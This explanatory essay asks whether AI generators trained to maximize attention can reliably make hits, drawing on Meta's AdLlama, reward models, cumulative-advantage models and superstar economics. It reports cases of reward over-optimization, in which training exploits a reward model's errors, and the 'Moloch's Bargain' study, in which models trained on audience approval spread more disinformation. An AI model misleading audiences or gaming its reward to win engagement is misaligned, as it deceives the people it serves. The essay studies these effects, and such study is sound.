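# Can AI Trained to Maximize Attention Reliably Produce Cultural Hits?

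## The question and the ideas it rests on

Generative AI systems write text, compose songs, and make images and video on request. To improve a system, developers choose a score and use a training procedure that gradually adjusts the system until its output scores higher. The score can be nearly anything a computer can record. Attention is an obvious candidate for songs and videos online, since platforms such as YouTube and TikTok already log what each person clicks on and how long they stay.

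Whether someone can reliably produce hits by training an AI system to maximize attention depends partly on machine learning and partly on a problem in sociology. Sociologists have long tried to explain why a few songs, books and films become far more popular than the rest, and why people who pick them for a living are so often wrong.

A *generator* is an AI system that produces content. *Engagement* is measured attention to a piece of content. If a viewer watches forty seconds of a clip and then likes it, both the viewing time and the like count. Platforms weigh such signals differently. According to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, Facebook ranks posts by a weighted average of likes, reactions, reshares and comments, while YouTube ranks videos by predicted viewing time. Before 2012, YouTube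 used *click-through rate*, which is clicks divided by the number of times an item appeared on screen (40 clicks from 1,000 showings is 4%). It changed the measure after clickbait thumbnails became widespread.

That episode matters here because a generator trained on clicks will get better at winning clicks and may not improve at anything else. Engagement is also a poor measure of approval. Researchers at Stanford (2026) studied the "For You" feed on X, formerly Twitter, and found that as the ranking algorithm got better at interpreting users' behaviour, its choices moved further from what those users said they valued.

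### The worry

If a developer can train a generator directly on attention, its owner might supply a large share of what people watch, hear and read. That share might grow, because a bigger audience would provide more attention data to train on.

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the technical version of the argument with Google's video generator Veo 3 in mind, in a post reproduced in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Video Platforms Will Make TikTok Look Tame*. A platform like TikTok has a finite stock of videos that people made at some expense. Creators learn what viewers like, ranking algorithms learn which video to show to whom, and Karpathy called the combination a "very, very poor optimizer". A generated video comes from a neural network, so gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's internal numbers to improve a score, could optimize the network directly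 for engagement, ad clicks or the dilation of viewers' pupils. Karpathy thought that even repeatedly rewriting the prompts, without changing the network, might be enough. The argument skips the step of measuring or modeling the viewer's reaction, which gradient descent requires because the viewer is outside the network, though platforms already measure reactions constantly.

Aransentin, a user of the forum LessWrong, described how this might work in practice and called the product "hyperslop" ("slop" being the usual insult for mass-produced AI content). The method is A/B testing, in which a company shows one version to some randomly chosen users and another version to others, then keeps whichever does better. An optimiser would change one setting of the generator, such as colour saturation, "cuteness" or an internal weight with no plain meaning. It would keep the change if engagement rose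 by a statistically reliable margin, then start the next test. Separate optimisers could run for American girls aged 16 to 18, for every subculture and, if generation got cheap enough, for each user. As evidence, Aransentin cites YouTube thumbnails, which years of such testing have filled with staring, open-mouthed faces.

People who build these products have voiced the same fear. In autumn 2025 OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing AI-generated videos. In *Sora 2*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it was easy to imagine everyone "being sucked into an RL-optimized slop feed". (RL is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward.) Fortune (2025) reported that Meta had opened Vibes, its own feed of AI videos, a week earlier. A few months later, OpenAI said in *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) that it was designing the ranking to favour creativity over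 passive scrolling, though views, likes and comments remained among the signals. Using those signals to rank finished videos is much milder than training the generator on them. Sora has been unavailable since April 26, 2026, so it was not much of a test.

Academic writers have applied the worry to culture as a whole. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, treat ideas, customs and works of art as variants that compete to spread. They argue that AI systems could search the space of possible works for whatever engages people most, and do so more powerfully than humans can. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, comes closest to a claim about shares of attention, arguing that AI content that beats human work on cost and personalisation "captures the cultural attention economy" and leaves human artists with less income and reach. Khraishi, Iglesias and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time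 Hyper-Personalized Generative AI Should Be Regulated*, are concerned about addiction. They expect generators to adapt within seconds to one person's reactions, and they want governments to oversee such systems much as they control addictive substances, above all for minors.

All of this is forecast and argument. *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the video-editing company Kapwing examined 10,742 TikTok videos and classed 59% of what new accounts saw as AI-generated junk. That figure measures the supply of AI video to new TikTok users, not whether any of those videos became a hit.

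### The counter-claim

The main reason for doubt is that hits depend partly on copying and on chance, so no amount of tuning can guarantee one.

A *hit* is a work whose audience is many times the average for works of its kind. If the average song gets 1,000 plays, a song with 200,000 is a hit. Gaps of roughly that size are normal online. Narayanan cites a 2022 analysis in which a TikTok account's most viewed video had, on average, 64 times as many views as the account's median video. On YouTube, the figure was 40. Because the videos compared are from the same account, the creator's fame or talent cannot explain much of the gap.

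Perhaps the top video was much better than the others. Checking this requires a measure of how good a work is that is not affected by its popularity. *Appeal* is how well a work does when people choose without seeing what others chose. For example, if listeners who see only band names and song titles download one song twice as often as another, it has twice the appeal. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, call this "quality". It does not measure artistic merit, and it depends as much on the audience as on the song, because a different group of listeners would produce different numbers.

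Outside experiments, people rarely choose without knowing what others chose. *Social influence* is the effect of that knowledge on their choice. For example, someone might play a song because the page lists 5,000 earlier downloads, when they would otherwise have scrolled past it. The download count is a *popularity signal*, a visible sign of other people's choices, as are charts and like counts. Where these signals are displayed, they lead to *cumulative advantage*, the process by which works that are ahead gain new audience faster because they are ahead. When a song enters the chart, for instance, people find it there and their plays keep it there.

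Early accidents then start to matter, because the final outcome depends on the order of early events. This is called *path dependence*. Suppose two equally appealing songs come out on the same day, and the first dozen listeners happen to prefer one of them. That song moves up the list, so later listeners see it sooner, and it finishes far ahead. With a different first dozen, the other song might have won.

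Salganik and colleagues tested this by letting the same songs compete in several parallel copies of one music market, and a song's share of the downloads could differ considerably between copies. They use *inherent unpredictability* to mean the variation that remains when the works, the audience and the starting conditions are identical. Where it exists, they write, "no measure of quality can precisely predict success" in a particular run. Narayanan makes the same point with a simulation of a social network in which each user who sees a post reshares it with a fixed probability. In two runs with the same users and network, the post reaches far more people in one than in the other and travels through a different part of the network.

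Training a generator shapes the content it produces, but whether that content becomes a hit depends partly on what happens among the audience after release. This would be true even if the generator produced the most appealing song possible.

The counter-claim has two limits. First, Salganik and colleagues also found that more appealing songs did better on average and that the best ones rarely did badly, so a generator that raised appeal would improve its owner's odds of a hit. Second, the claim applies only to works that many people encounter. A clip generated for a single viewer can never be a hit, and that viewer has nobody to copy. If hyperslop became fully personal, it might absorb hours of everyone's day without producing a single hit, and the worry about attention would still have come true.

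### What "reliably" can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from running together different promises that a hit-making machine might keep.

The most modest promise is to raise the average response to each item. For example, a company might tune its generator so that viewers watch its clips for 22 seconds instead of 20. An A/B test can show whether this happened. Karpathy and Aransentin mostly describe this kind of improvement. But the average can rise because every clip gains two seconds, without any clip becoming a hit.

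Knowing beforehand which item will be a hit is far harder, because it requires *ex-ante prediction*, a forecast that uses only what is known before release. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) contrasts this with "peeking", or *early-signal prediction*, in which the forecaster first watches how an item does in its opening hours or days. Martin and colleagues liken peeking to saying that a thing will succeed tomorrow because it is successful today. A film's opening weekend is a good guide to its total takings, and a studio can shift its marketing budget accordingly, but this doesn't help someone who still has to make the film. Only an ex-ante forecast can be used to choose which features a creator, or a training procedure, should aim for.

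Claims that AI can predict hits need careful checking. A June 2023 paper reported 97% accuracy in predicting hit songs, and the press covered it widely. Researchers at Princeton then found that the model had been tested on data that was the same as, or similar to, its training data, an error known as data leakage.

Finally, a company might be unable to predict which songs will be hits and still count on having some. Suppose it releases 10,000 songs a year and each has a one in 1,000 chance of becoming a hit, independently of the others. It would expect ten hits a year. It would get between 4 and 16 in about 96% of years, and none in fewer than one year in 20,000. This kind of reliability requires only volume and a steady probability. The assumption of independence is weak, however, because songs compete for the same listeners. As Narayanan notes, attention is finite, so only so much content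 can be going viral at once.

The counter-claim most strongly challenges the idea that anyone can know beforehand which work will be a hit. AI could still raise the average success of the works it makes, or produce hits at a steady rate across a large catalogue. Someone who hears "AI can reliably make hits" should ask which of these three the speaker means.

### Measuring inequality and predictability

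Two numbers recur in research on hits. The *Gini coefficient* describes how unequally a group of works shares an audience. Salganik and colleagues compute it by taking the difference in market share between every pair of songs and averaging, with a scaling factor that puts complete equality at 0 and the greatest inequality at 1:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |mᵢ − mⱼ| ÷ (2S Σₖ mₖ)

In this formula, mᵢ is the market share of song i and S is the number of songs. Suppose four songs have 10, 20, 30 and 140 downloads. Their shares are 5%, 10%, 15% and 70%. The six pairwise differences are 5, 10, 65, 5, 60 and 55 percentage points, which add up to 200 points, or 2.0. The formula counts each pair in both directions, giving 4.0, and divides by 2 × 4 × 1 = 8, so G is 0.5. G would be 0 if each song had 50 downloads, and 0.75, the highest value possible with four songs, if one song had all 200. That maximum approaches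 1 as the number of songs grows.

The Gini coefficient does not depend on which song wins. If the first and fourth songs swapped totals, so that the first had the 140 downloads, G would still be 0.5. A market can therefore be very unequal, and to the same degree every time, even though nobody can predict which song will win.

*R²* (pronounced "R squared") deals with that other matter. It is the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast explains:

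R² = 1 − Σ(forecast − actual)² ÷ Σ(average − actual)²

A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecaster who knows nothing about the individual songs and predicts the average for each scores 0. The average for the four songs above is 50 downloads, and their squared distances from it add up to 11,000. Suppose a talent scout forecasts 10, 20, 30 and 60. The scout is exactly right about three songs and 80 downloads short on the hit, for a squared error of 6,400 and an R² of about 0.42. In a market with hits, the hits account for most of the variation, so a forecaster can be right about nearly every song and still score badly.

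Martin and colleagues use R² to separate what they call skill from luck. In their model, a work's success is some function of its stable attributes, including its appeal, plus random noise. If noise accounts for 60% of the variation, even a forecaster who knows every attribute perfectly cannot exceed an R² of 0.4. In practice, a low R² can come from a poor forecast or a lot of luck, and it is impossible to tell which from R² alone.

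Either measure needs a list of things to compare, and for attention there are several possible lists. *Concentration*, the share of total attention that the few largest hold, can be measured among single works, among producers (the artists, studios or channels that release works), among the makers of AI tools, or among platforms. The results can differ widely for the same market. If one studio had released all four of the songs above, the leading work would hold 70% of the attention and the leading producer 100%. Sahoo also proposes tracking the proportion of widely consumed works, weighted by attention, that were created mainly by humans. That proportion could fall a long way if thousands of small producers used AI, even if none of them held much of the audience.

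## How a generator is trained on attention, and how much it gains

Meta has already used clicks to train AdLlama, a text generator that writes Facebook advertisements, and tested it on its own customers. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) explains how Meta built the system and how much it gained.

AdLlama runs inside a tool called Text Generation. An advertiser writes an ad, the tool suggests other wordings, and the advertiser chooses up to five versions for Facebook to show. The tool's first release, in November 2023, used a version of Meta's Llama 2 language model trained to imitate sample ads. Its training included no data on which ads people click.

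### From clicks to a score

Karpathy's argument did not include a model of the viewer's reaction. Meta added one with a *reward model*, a second neural network that takes an ad as input and returns a score, r, for how well the ad should do.

The data came from an older tool in which advertisers entered several human-written versions of an ad's text while the image, title and targeting stayed the same. Jiang and colleagues kept versions that Facebook had shown at least 2,000 times. They paired versions of the same ad and marked the one with the higher click-through rate as the winner, which gave them about 7 million pairs. Comparing versions of the same ad matters because a restaurant's ad may get more clicks than an estate agent's for reasons unrelated to the writing.

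The reward model turns two scores into a probability that text 1 beats text 2:

P(1 beats 2) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Equal scores give a 50% chance of winning, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to give the actual winners high probabilities. Jiang and colleagues also tried a network that predicted each ad's click-through rate directly, but it was worse at ranking similar texts.

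On new pairs, the reward model picked the winner about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the errors probably come from the data. If two texts have true click-through rates of 3.1% and 3.3% and each is shown 2,000 times, the worse text will have the higher measured rate about 36% of the time by chance. The older tool also searched for the most engaging version while the ad was running, so two versions may not have reached quite the same people.

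### From a score to a generator

Reinforcement learning comes next. The generator writes an ad, the reward model scores it, and the training procedure changes the generator's internal numbers slightly so that high-scoring texts become likelier. Over many rounds, the procedure tries to maximize the average of this quantity:

r(x, y) − β · KL − α · length(y)

Here x is the prompt with the advertiser's original text, y is the new version, and r is the reward model's score. The other two terms are penalties weighted by β and α.

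KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the generator differs from the imitation model it started as. Each text contributes the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the new generator to its probability under the imitation model, so a text that has become 20 times more likely contributes about 3. The KL is the average contribution over the texts that the new generator writes. The last term measures the text's length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Jiang and colleagues added it because the generator tended to write ads that were too long.

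In a made-up example, β is 0.1 and α is 0.01. A 40-token ad with a score of 2.0 and a log ratio of 3 comes to 2.0 − 0.3 − 0.4 = 1.3. An 80-token ad with a score of 2.3 and a log ratio of 9 comes to 2.3 − 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.6. Training therefore favours the first ad, even though the second has a higher score before the penalties.

The drift penalty is needed because the reward model only estimates what users will do. Even with the penalty, Jiang and colleagues found that scores kept rising after the ads started becoming repetitive or irrelevant. This is *over-optimization*, in which training exploits the reward model's mistakes. They therefore chose a saved copy of the generator from before the decline, using a second reward model trained on different data and a small number of human judgments.

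AdLlama learned about clicks in a single round of training, only from old ads written by people. No Facebook user reacted to AdLlama's own ads during training. Aransentin's "hyperslop" would collect new reactions after every change, a kind of loop that Jiang and colleagues mention only as future work.

### What AdLlama gained

From February 16 to April 25, 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to one of two versions of the tool. About half got AdLlama. The others got the imitation model that Meta had trained further on clicks to make AdLlama, so the difference between the groups measures the effect of that training. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations during the test.

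AdLlama raised the click-through rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%, or two more clicks per 1,000 showings. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 3% of the time (p = 0.0296). The size of the gain is uncertain, because the standard error that Jiang and colleagues report implies a 95% range of roughly 0.7% to 13%. Without adjusting for differences between advertisers, the rates were 3.04% and 3.44%, a gain of about 13%.

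Some of the gain may come from having more variations of each ad rather than from better writing. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more variations, though no more ads. Facebook's delivery system favours whichever variation does best, so extra variations raise the chance of including a strong one.

A gain of this size is worth having for a company that buys millions of showings, but it is tiny compared with the gap between an average work and a hit.

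### Larger gains elsewhere

AdLlama was built on a small model from 2023, and later work has done better. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes another system at Meta that leaves the generator unchanged. A model trained on past A/B tests ranks five drafts, and the generator writes five more with the ranked list in its prompt. This is close to Karpathy's suggestion that rewriting prompts might be enough.

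In its main test, Meta sent 50 versions of a promotional email to 5.1 million people. People wrote ten of the versions, and the system refined the other 40. The best AI version had an open rate 45.1% higher than the best human one, and two smaller campaigns gave gains of 46.7% and 36.2%. These figures compare the best of many AI versions with the best of a few human ones, which favours the AI even if the typical AI version is no better. The ranking model could not have found the winner by itself, because it ranked that version 19th, and the version it ranked first finished 43rd of 50.

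Further rewriting against a fixed predictor also made the texts worse after the first round. Lee and colleagues scored the drafts with a separate model trained on other experiments. One round of refinement raised the average score by 0.355 over the original drafts, but the gain fell to 0.221 after a second round and 0.160 after a third. New reactions from real users might prevent this decline, but collecting them takes time and loses some of the audience.

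Part of the problem is predicting clicks. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) used headline tests that the news site Upworthy ran between 2013 and 2015, taking from each test the two headlines whose click-through rates differed most clearly. When asked which headline a reader would click, a language model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) picked the winner 53.7% of the time. After training on the click records, the same model was right 86.5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, a far stronger general model, reached 72.1% without such training.

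One reason is that the untrained model favoured headlines with question marks, which got fewer clicks. A model therefore learns something from click data that general ability does not supply, and the owner of a platform has more of that data than anyone else. The 86.5% is not comparable with AdLlama's 57%, because Jung and An selected pairs with clear winners. Their best model picked the top headline 47% of the time when choosing from a whole test, which had about four headlines on average.

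Most of this evidence concerns short texts. *Social Reward* (2024) describes a reward model for images, built from the choices of people who used generated pictures in their own creative work, and *PushGen* (2025) covers phone notifications that advertise short videos. Video itself is harder. Jung and An's model, trained to predict from captions which of two clips a user would watch for longer, was right only 56% of the time. It did better at telling videos with many likes per view from those with few, with 72% accuracy from the title and category and 79% when descriptions of four frames were added. A reward model that processes the whole video might do better.

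### A simulated network as the reward

Real reactions are slow and expensive to collect, so some researchers simulate them. In *Engagement-Driven Content Generation with Large Language Models* (2024), Coppolillo, Cinus and colleagues trained a small language model to write posts for an artificial social network. Each user in the network has an opinion between 0 and 1, and a separate program gives each post a sentiment score on the same scale. A user engages if their opinion is within 0.2 of the post's score. The user's followers then see the post, and the process continues until nobody new engages.

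A post with a score of 0.9, for example, will engage a user at 0.8 and pass to that user's followers. If those followers are all at 0.5, the post spreads no further. The reward is the square root of the number of engaged users times a readability score, which keeps the posts from turning into gibberish.

In most set-ups, the trained model came close to the largest audience the simulated network allowed. In networks with negative opinions, it learned to write negative posts and beat much larger models without this training, including GPT-4o. But the only property of a post that affected its spread was its sentiment, measured as a single number. The model learned to produce the sentiment that suited the network, which is little evidence of whether it could write something real people would pass on.

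The simulator also leaves out chance and popularity signals. The same post from the same account always reaches the same users, and no user becomes more interested in a post because many others liked it.

Coppolillo and colleagues compared generated posts with real tweets about the Brexit referendum. Their simulator estimated that a generated post for leaving the EU would reach 2,799 users and a real tweet 2,700. For remaining, it estimated 2,422 for the generated post and 3,739 for the real tweet. To check the simulator, they compared its estimates for the most engaging tweets with actual retweets. Tweets with higher estimates tended to get more retweets, but the estimates were far too high. On their fitted line, a tweet that engages 3,000 simulated users gets about 240 retweets. The match also looks closer than it is because they fitted the line with a method that sets aside outliers.

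### Winning by misleading

Training can worsen any quality that the reward leaves out. AdLlama's objective penalizes length and drift but has no term for truth, and its test measured clicks, showings and the number of ads, not accuracy.

El and Zou (2025) looked directly for this side effect in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained two open language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts about news stories. The model wrote two versions for each product, candidate or story. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini from short biographies, chose between the two, and training reinforced the majority's choice. A second training method also taught the model to predict the reasons the simulated people gave. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

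Training made the models slightly better at winning comparisons. With the second method, Qwen's social media posts won 57.5% of comparisons with the untrained model's posts, where 50% would be a tie. The share of its posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. In one example, the source article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80. In another, a sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, though the product description did not mention the material.

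Llama's election messages won 54.9% of comparisons after the same training, and disinformation in them rose from 5.1% to 6.4%. In Llama's social media posts, however, disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5% even as the posts won more often, so a model can gain an audience without spreading more disinformation.

GPT-4o labeled the texts, and its labels mostly agreed with human ones on a sample of 100. The results depend more on the simulated audience than on GPT-4o's labeling. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with bare demographic profiles, the models still gained, and misleading sales claims and populist rhetoric still rose. Disinformation in election messages did not change on average. In social media posts, it rose sharply in one of four training runs and fell in the other three.

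The gain in persuasion seems to carry over to people. Human participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. El and Zou did not train on human reactions, and they note that real audiences might recognize false claims and punish them. It is fair to conclude that training on audience approval can increase misleading content, sometimes a lot, but winning does not bring a fixed increase.

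### Why a better click rate is not a hit

AdLlama's reward is based on click-through rate, which averages thousands of people's separate decisions about whether to click an ad. El and Zou's simulated people also choose without learning what the others chose. Both rewards measure something close to appeal.

Chance affects such an average less as the number of responses grows, because random differences between users cancel out. With 2,000 showings each, an ad with a true rate of 3.1% gets a higher measured rate than one with a true rate of 3.3% about 36% of the time. With 200,000 showings each, this happens about once in 6,000 comparisons.

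When people's responses influence one another, chance differences may not cancel out, because cumulative advantage can magnify an early accident as the audience grows. Hits depend on this process, which a click-through rate doesn't measure.

AdLlama increased the number of clicks that advertisers got, but Jiang and colleagues found no evidence that it changed the number of times Facebook showed their ads. An ad's budget largely determines how often it is shown, while a song or video depends on sharing, ranking and luck. For songs and videos, the number of times they are shown accounts for most of the difference between a hit and everything else.

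A video can have a large audience but a low response per viewer. *Beyond Views* (2017) describes a YouTube cooking channel whose videos averaged 159,508 views, although viewers watched only 18% of them on average. The same study predicted the average percentage watched with an R² of 0.77, so at least one kind of response per viewer is fairly predictable.

### What goes wrong with view counts

A developer who wants hits might instead reward total views, which reflect the effects of sharing and ranking but also luck.

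Suppose a company makes two kinds of clip. Kind A has more appeal, since 12% of people who see its thumbnail click on it, compared with 10% for kind B. The platform shows most clips to 1,000 people, but one in ten of each kind catches on through some early accident and is shown to 100,000. An A clip therefore gets either 120 or 12,000 views, and a B clip either 100 or 10,000.

The company makes ten clips of each kind and trains its generator on average views. If one A clip and two B clips catch on, A averages 1,308 views and B averages 2,080, so training pushes the generator towards B, the less appealing kind. With ten clips of each kind, B averages more views than A in about 34% of batches. This falls to about 32% with 100 clips of each kind and about 7% with 1,000. If the company compared click-through rates instead, even ten clips of each kind would give the wrong order less than once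 in 100,000 batches.

Another problem with real data is that famous accounts get more views for anything they post. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) points out that a model trained on observed outcomes learns to write texts that are correlated with good outcomes but may not cause them. If celebrities often post blurry selfies, a generator trained on views may learn to make them.

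Researchers have used totals anyway. *Behavior Optimized Image Generation* (2023) describes a dataset for training image generators on the likes that companies' tweets received. The successful tweets averaged 5,253 likes and the unsuccessful ones 3. The researchers collected each tweet's company name, time, text and images, but not how many people saw it. The images alone can hardly explain so large a gap.

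A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model may not help. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that such a penalty can fail when the errors in a reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Suppose the reward model overrates one text in a million by 10,000 points. A generator that writes such texts 1% of the time gains 100 points on average, while its KL divergence from the original model, which measures the drift, rises by only about 0.08. If the errors followed a bell curve, a one-in-a-million error would be under five standard deviations, and the same shift would gain about 0.05 of a standard deviation.

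The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured seemed to have the harmless kind of error. But view counts are themselves heavy-tailed, so a reward model trained on them could have the dangerous kind. For instance, it could give a huge score to a phrase just because the phrase appeared in one viral post.

The usual correction is to compare like with like. Each AdLlama training pair came from a single ad. One of Jung and An's models includes a separate term for each article's overall appeal, so that a headline gets no credit for a good story. Dividing views by showings removes much of the luck in how widely the platform spread a clip. But these corrections also remove the information about spread, which was the developer's reason for using total views. Rewarding shares per viewer would recover a little of that information, since people have to share a clip for it to spread, but it would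 not show whether the clip's popularity made later viewers more likely to choose it.

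## Why small differences in appeal become large differences in success

A song or video producer with an advantage like AdLlama's 6.7% might get hardly any more audience, about 7% more, or nearly the whole audience, depending on how people choose what to hear and watch. Economists have argued for both the smallest and the largest of these effects.

### Two theories of stardom

In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), Sherwin Rosen argued that a slightly better performer can take most of a market. Before recording, even the best singer could reach only as many people as a hall would hold, so lesser singers had audiences too. A recording costs almost nothing to copy, so one singer can serve everybody. Rosen also assumed that people prefer one excellent performance to several mediocre ones. According to Schulze's *Superstars*, an entry in a handbook of cultural economics, Rosen modeled this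 preference by giving each performance a fixed cost to the consumer. One such cost is time, since a dull album takes as long to play as a good one.

Suppose an album takes up $9 worth of a listener's time. Singer A's album gives 100 units of enjoyment and singer B's gives 110. If A gives the album away, listeners spend 9 cents' worth of time per unit. B can charge 90 cents and match that, because $9 of time plus the 90 cents, divided by 110 units, is also 9 cents per unit. At 89 cents, B's album is the better deal for every listener. With a million listeners, B earns $890,000 and A earns nothing, although B's album gives only 10% more enjoyment.

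This works only if listeners agree about who is better. Schulze notes that they must also be able to perceive the difference in quality, though it can be small. He adds that there are far more stars than Rosen's model predicts, because tastes differ and people like variety. The need for a perceptible difference could be a serious obstacle for a generator trained on clicks. Meta needed a large test to detect AdLlama's gain, and no single Facebook user could have noticed it.

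Moshe Adler replied to Rosen in 1985 that stars need not be more talented than their rivals, an argument he restates in *Stardom and Talent* (2005). The more people know about an artist, the more they enjoy the artist's work. Adler calls this knowledge *consumption capital*. People build it by listening, talking to others who know the artist, and reading press coverage. Popular artists are easier to talk and read about, so people gain by choosing whoever others have chosen. At the start, consumers pick at random among equally talented artists. One artist happens to get a few more followers, others switch to join them, and the lead keeps growing.

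Once a star is established, an equally talented rival cannot win the audience even by charging less. Suppose a song's value to a listener is its quality plus up to 30 points for popularity, in proportion to the share of people who know the artist. A song of quality 100 by a star whom 80% of people know scores 124. A song of quality 110 by a newcomer whom nobody knows scores 110. The newcomer would have to be known to about 47% of people to draw level.

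The two theories therefore predict different outcomes for an AI producer whose songs are slightly better than everyone else's. In Rosen's model, the producer takes most of the market once listeners can hear the difference. In Adler's, it gets little, because a slight advantage doesn't make up for being unknown. AI's bigger advantage may be cost. A producer that matches the star's quality at a lower price captures the market under Rosen's assumptions but not under Adler's. However, Adler assumes that artists are equally talented, so applying his theory to a better newcomer goes slightly beyond its assumptions. In a new genre without stars, a small advantage might decide who gets the first followers.

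Attempts to test the theories on real careers have been inconclusive. Schulze describes a study by William Hamlen of 115 singers who recorded between 1955 and 1987. Hamlen measured the harmonic richness of their voices and found that record sales rose much less than proportionally with it, whereas Rosen's theory predicts that they rise more than proportionally. But a rich voice is not what makes a pop star, and Schulze gives Bob Dylan as an example of a star without one.

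Kee Chung and Raymond Cox studied gold records from 1958 to 1989. Among performers with at least one, the share with i gold records was close to 1 ÷ (i(i + 1)), so about half had one, a sixth had two, and a tenth had ten or more. A process in which buyers copy earlier buyers produces this pattern even without differences in talent. Schulze points out that differences in quality combined with varied tastes could also produce it, so we can infer little from the inequality of success about whether the winners were lucky.

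Better evidence for luck comes from the Queen Elisabeth piano competition in Belgium. Adler cites research by Victor Ginsburgh and Jan van Ours, who found that the order in which the pianists play affects the results, although the organisers assign it at random. Pianists who do well there go on to have more successful careers, so part of that success comes from the random playing order. These findings don't show why audiences follow the winners. They may want to hear whoever others are hearing, as Adler suggests, or they may believe that the judges found the best pianist.

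Robert Frank and Philip Cook, in *The Winner-Take-All Society* (1995), extended the idea to many other professions. In a *winner-take-all market*, rewards depend on rank, so coming a close second can pay very little. One cause they give is that people can remember only so many names, so competition to be among them grows ever fiercer. They argued that the large prizes tempt too many people into trying. Rosen answered that people with poor chances soon find out and quit. His answer applies less to a company that generates songs with AI, which can keep trying because each failed song costs it almost nothing.

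### Copying and nothing else

The simplest way to model Adler's snowball one choice at a time is the *Pólya urn*, which starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. In the musical version, two equally appealing songs start with one download each, and every new listener picks a song with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far.

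The chance that the first two listeners both pick the red song is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. The chance that both pick the blue song is also 1/3, which leaves a 1/3 chance that they pick different songs. However many listeners follow, every possible total for the red song remains equally likely. After 1,000 choices, it is as likely to have been chosen 3 times as 500 or 997 times. In about a fifth of runs, one song ends up with more than 90% of the downloads. If listeners chose by tossing a coin instead, each song would get between 47% and 53% in about 95% of runs.

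The split between the songs soon stops changing much. A song that wins 70 of the first 100 choices will finish with between about 60% and 78% of the downloads in 95% of runs. *Duration and Intensity of Cumulative Advantage Competitions* (2014), by Jiang, Sun and colleagues (a different team from the one behind AdLlama), calculates how long the lead can still change hands. When both songs start with one download, the chance that they are ever level again after choice t is about 0.8 ÷ √t. At choice 100 that chance is 8%, so the song then ahead stays ahead for good in about 92% of runs.

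### What a 10% advantage does

Jiang, Sun and colleagues also let one song be better. If the better song has X downloads and its rival has Y, the next listener picks the better one with this probability:

P = rX ÷ (rX + Y)

With r = 1.1, the better song has a 10% advantage in appeal, which multiplies its past downloads by 1.1. When the two songs have equal downloads, listeners choose the better one 52.4% of the time. It always takes the lead eventually, and its share approaches 100%, so here a small difference in appeal does become an enormous difference in success.

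But this takes a long time. On average, the better song's downloads grow at a percentage rate 1.1 times its rival's, so Y grows roughly as X to the power 1/1.1, and the ratio Y/X shrinks as X to the power −1/11. Over about a million choices, that ratio falls only to about 0.28 of its early value.

If early luck gives the weaker song 200 downloads and the better song 100, the better song doesn't catch up until each has 204,800. If the weaker song starts with 300, the better song needs almost 18 million downloads to catch up. When both songs start with one download, the weaker song is still ahead after a million choices in about 22% of runs. If people didn't copy each other's choices, it would have about a one-in-a-million chance of being ahead after just 10,000 choices.

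In one contest that Jiang, Sun and colleagues simulated, the song with a 10% advantage trailed until choice 69,426. With the same random numbers and a 20% advantage, it won quickly. Larger advantages help disproportionately in this model. A song trailing two to one must grow 2,048-fold to catch up if it is 10% better, but only 64-fold if it is 20% better. With an advantage the size of AdLlama's 6.7%, it would have to grow about 62,000-fold, and few songs or videos stay in circulation long enough for that.

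### When people also follow their own taste

Every listener in the urn is swayed by the download counts. Colbaugh, Glass and Ormerod (2009), in *Predictability and Prediction for an Experimental Cultural Market*, use a model in which people also have minds of their own. They designed it to describe the download experiment by Salganik and colleagues. A person choosing between songs A and B picks A with this probability:

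P(A) = βπ + (1 − β)f

Here π is A's appeal as a probability, and f is its current share of the choices. The weight β, unrelated to the β in AdLlama's training, runs from 0 to 1. At β = 1 people ignore each other's choices, and at β = 0 the model becomes the Pólya urn. If A's appeal is 60%, its current share is 20% and β is 0.1, the next person picks A with probability 0.06 + 0.18, or 24%.

The effect of an early accident fades roughly as t to the power −β, where t is the number of choices made so far. The next choice changes A's share by an average of (P(A) − f) ÷ (t + 1), which equals −β(f − π) ÷ (t + 1) under the formula for P(A). On average, each choice therefore multiplies the gap between A's share and its appeal, f − π, by 1 − β/(t + 1). Multiplying these factors together from choice s to choice t gives roughly (s/t)^β. Hisakado and Mori (2009) reach the same result in *Phase transition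 and information cascade in a voting model* for a population in which some voters are independent and the rest copy.

From choice 10 to choice 10,000, s/t is 1/1,000, so about half of the deviation remains if β is 0.1 and about 3% if β is 0.5. Suppose song A's appeal warrants 60% of the market, but it gets only two of the first ten choices. Its average share passes 50% by about choice 160 if β is 0.5, but takes about 10.5 million choices to do so if β is 0.1.

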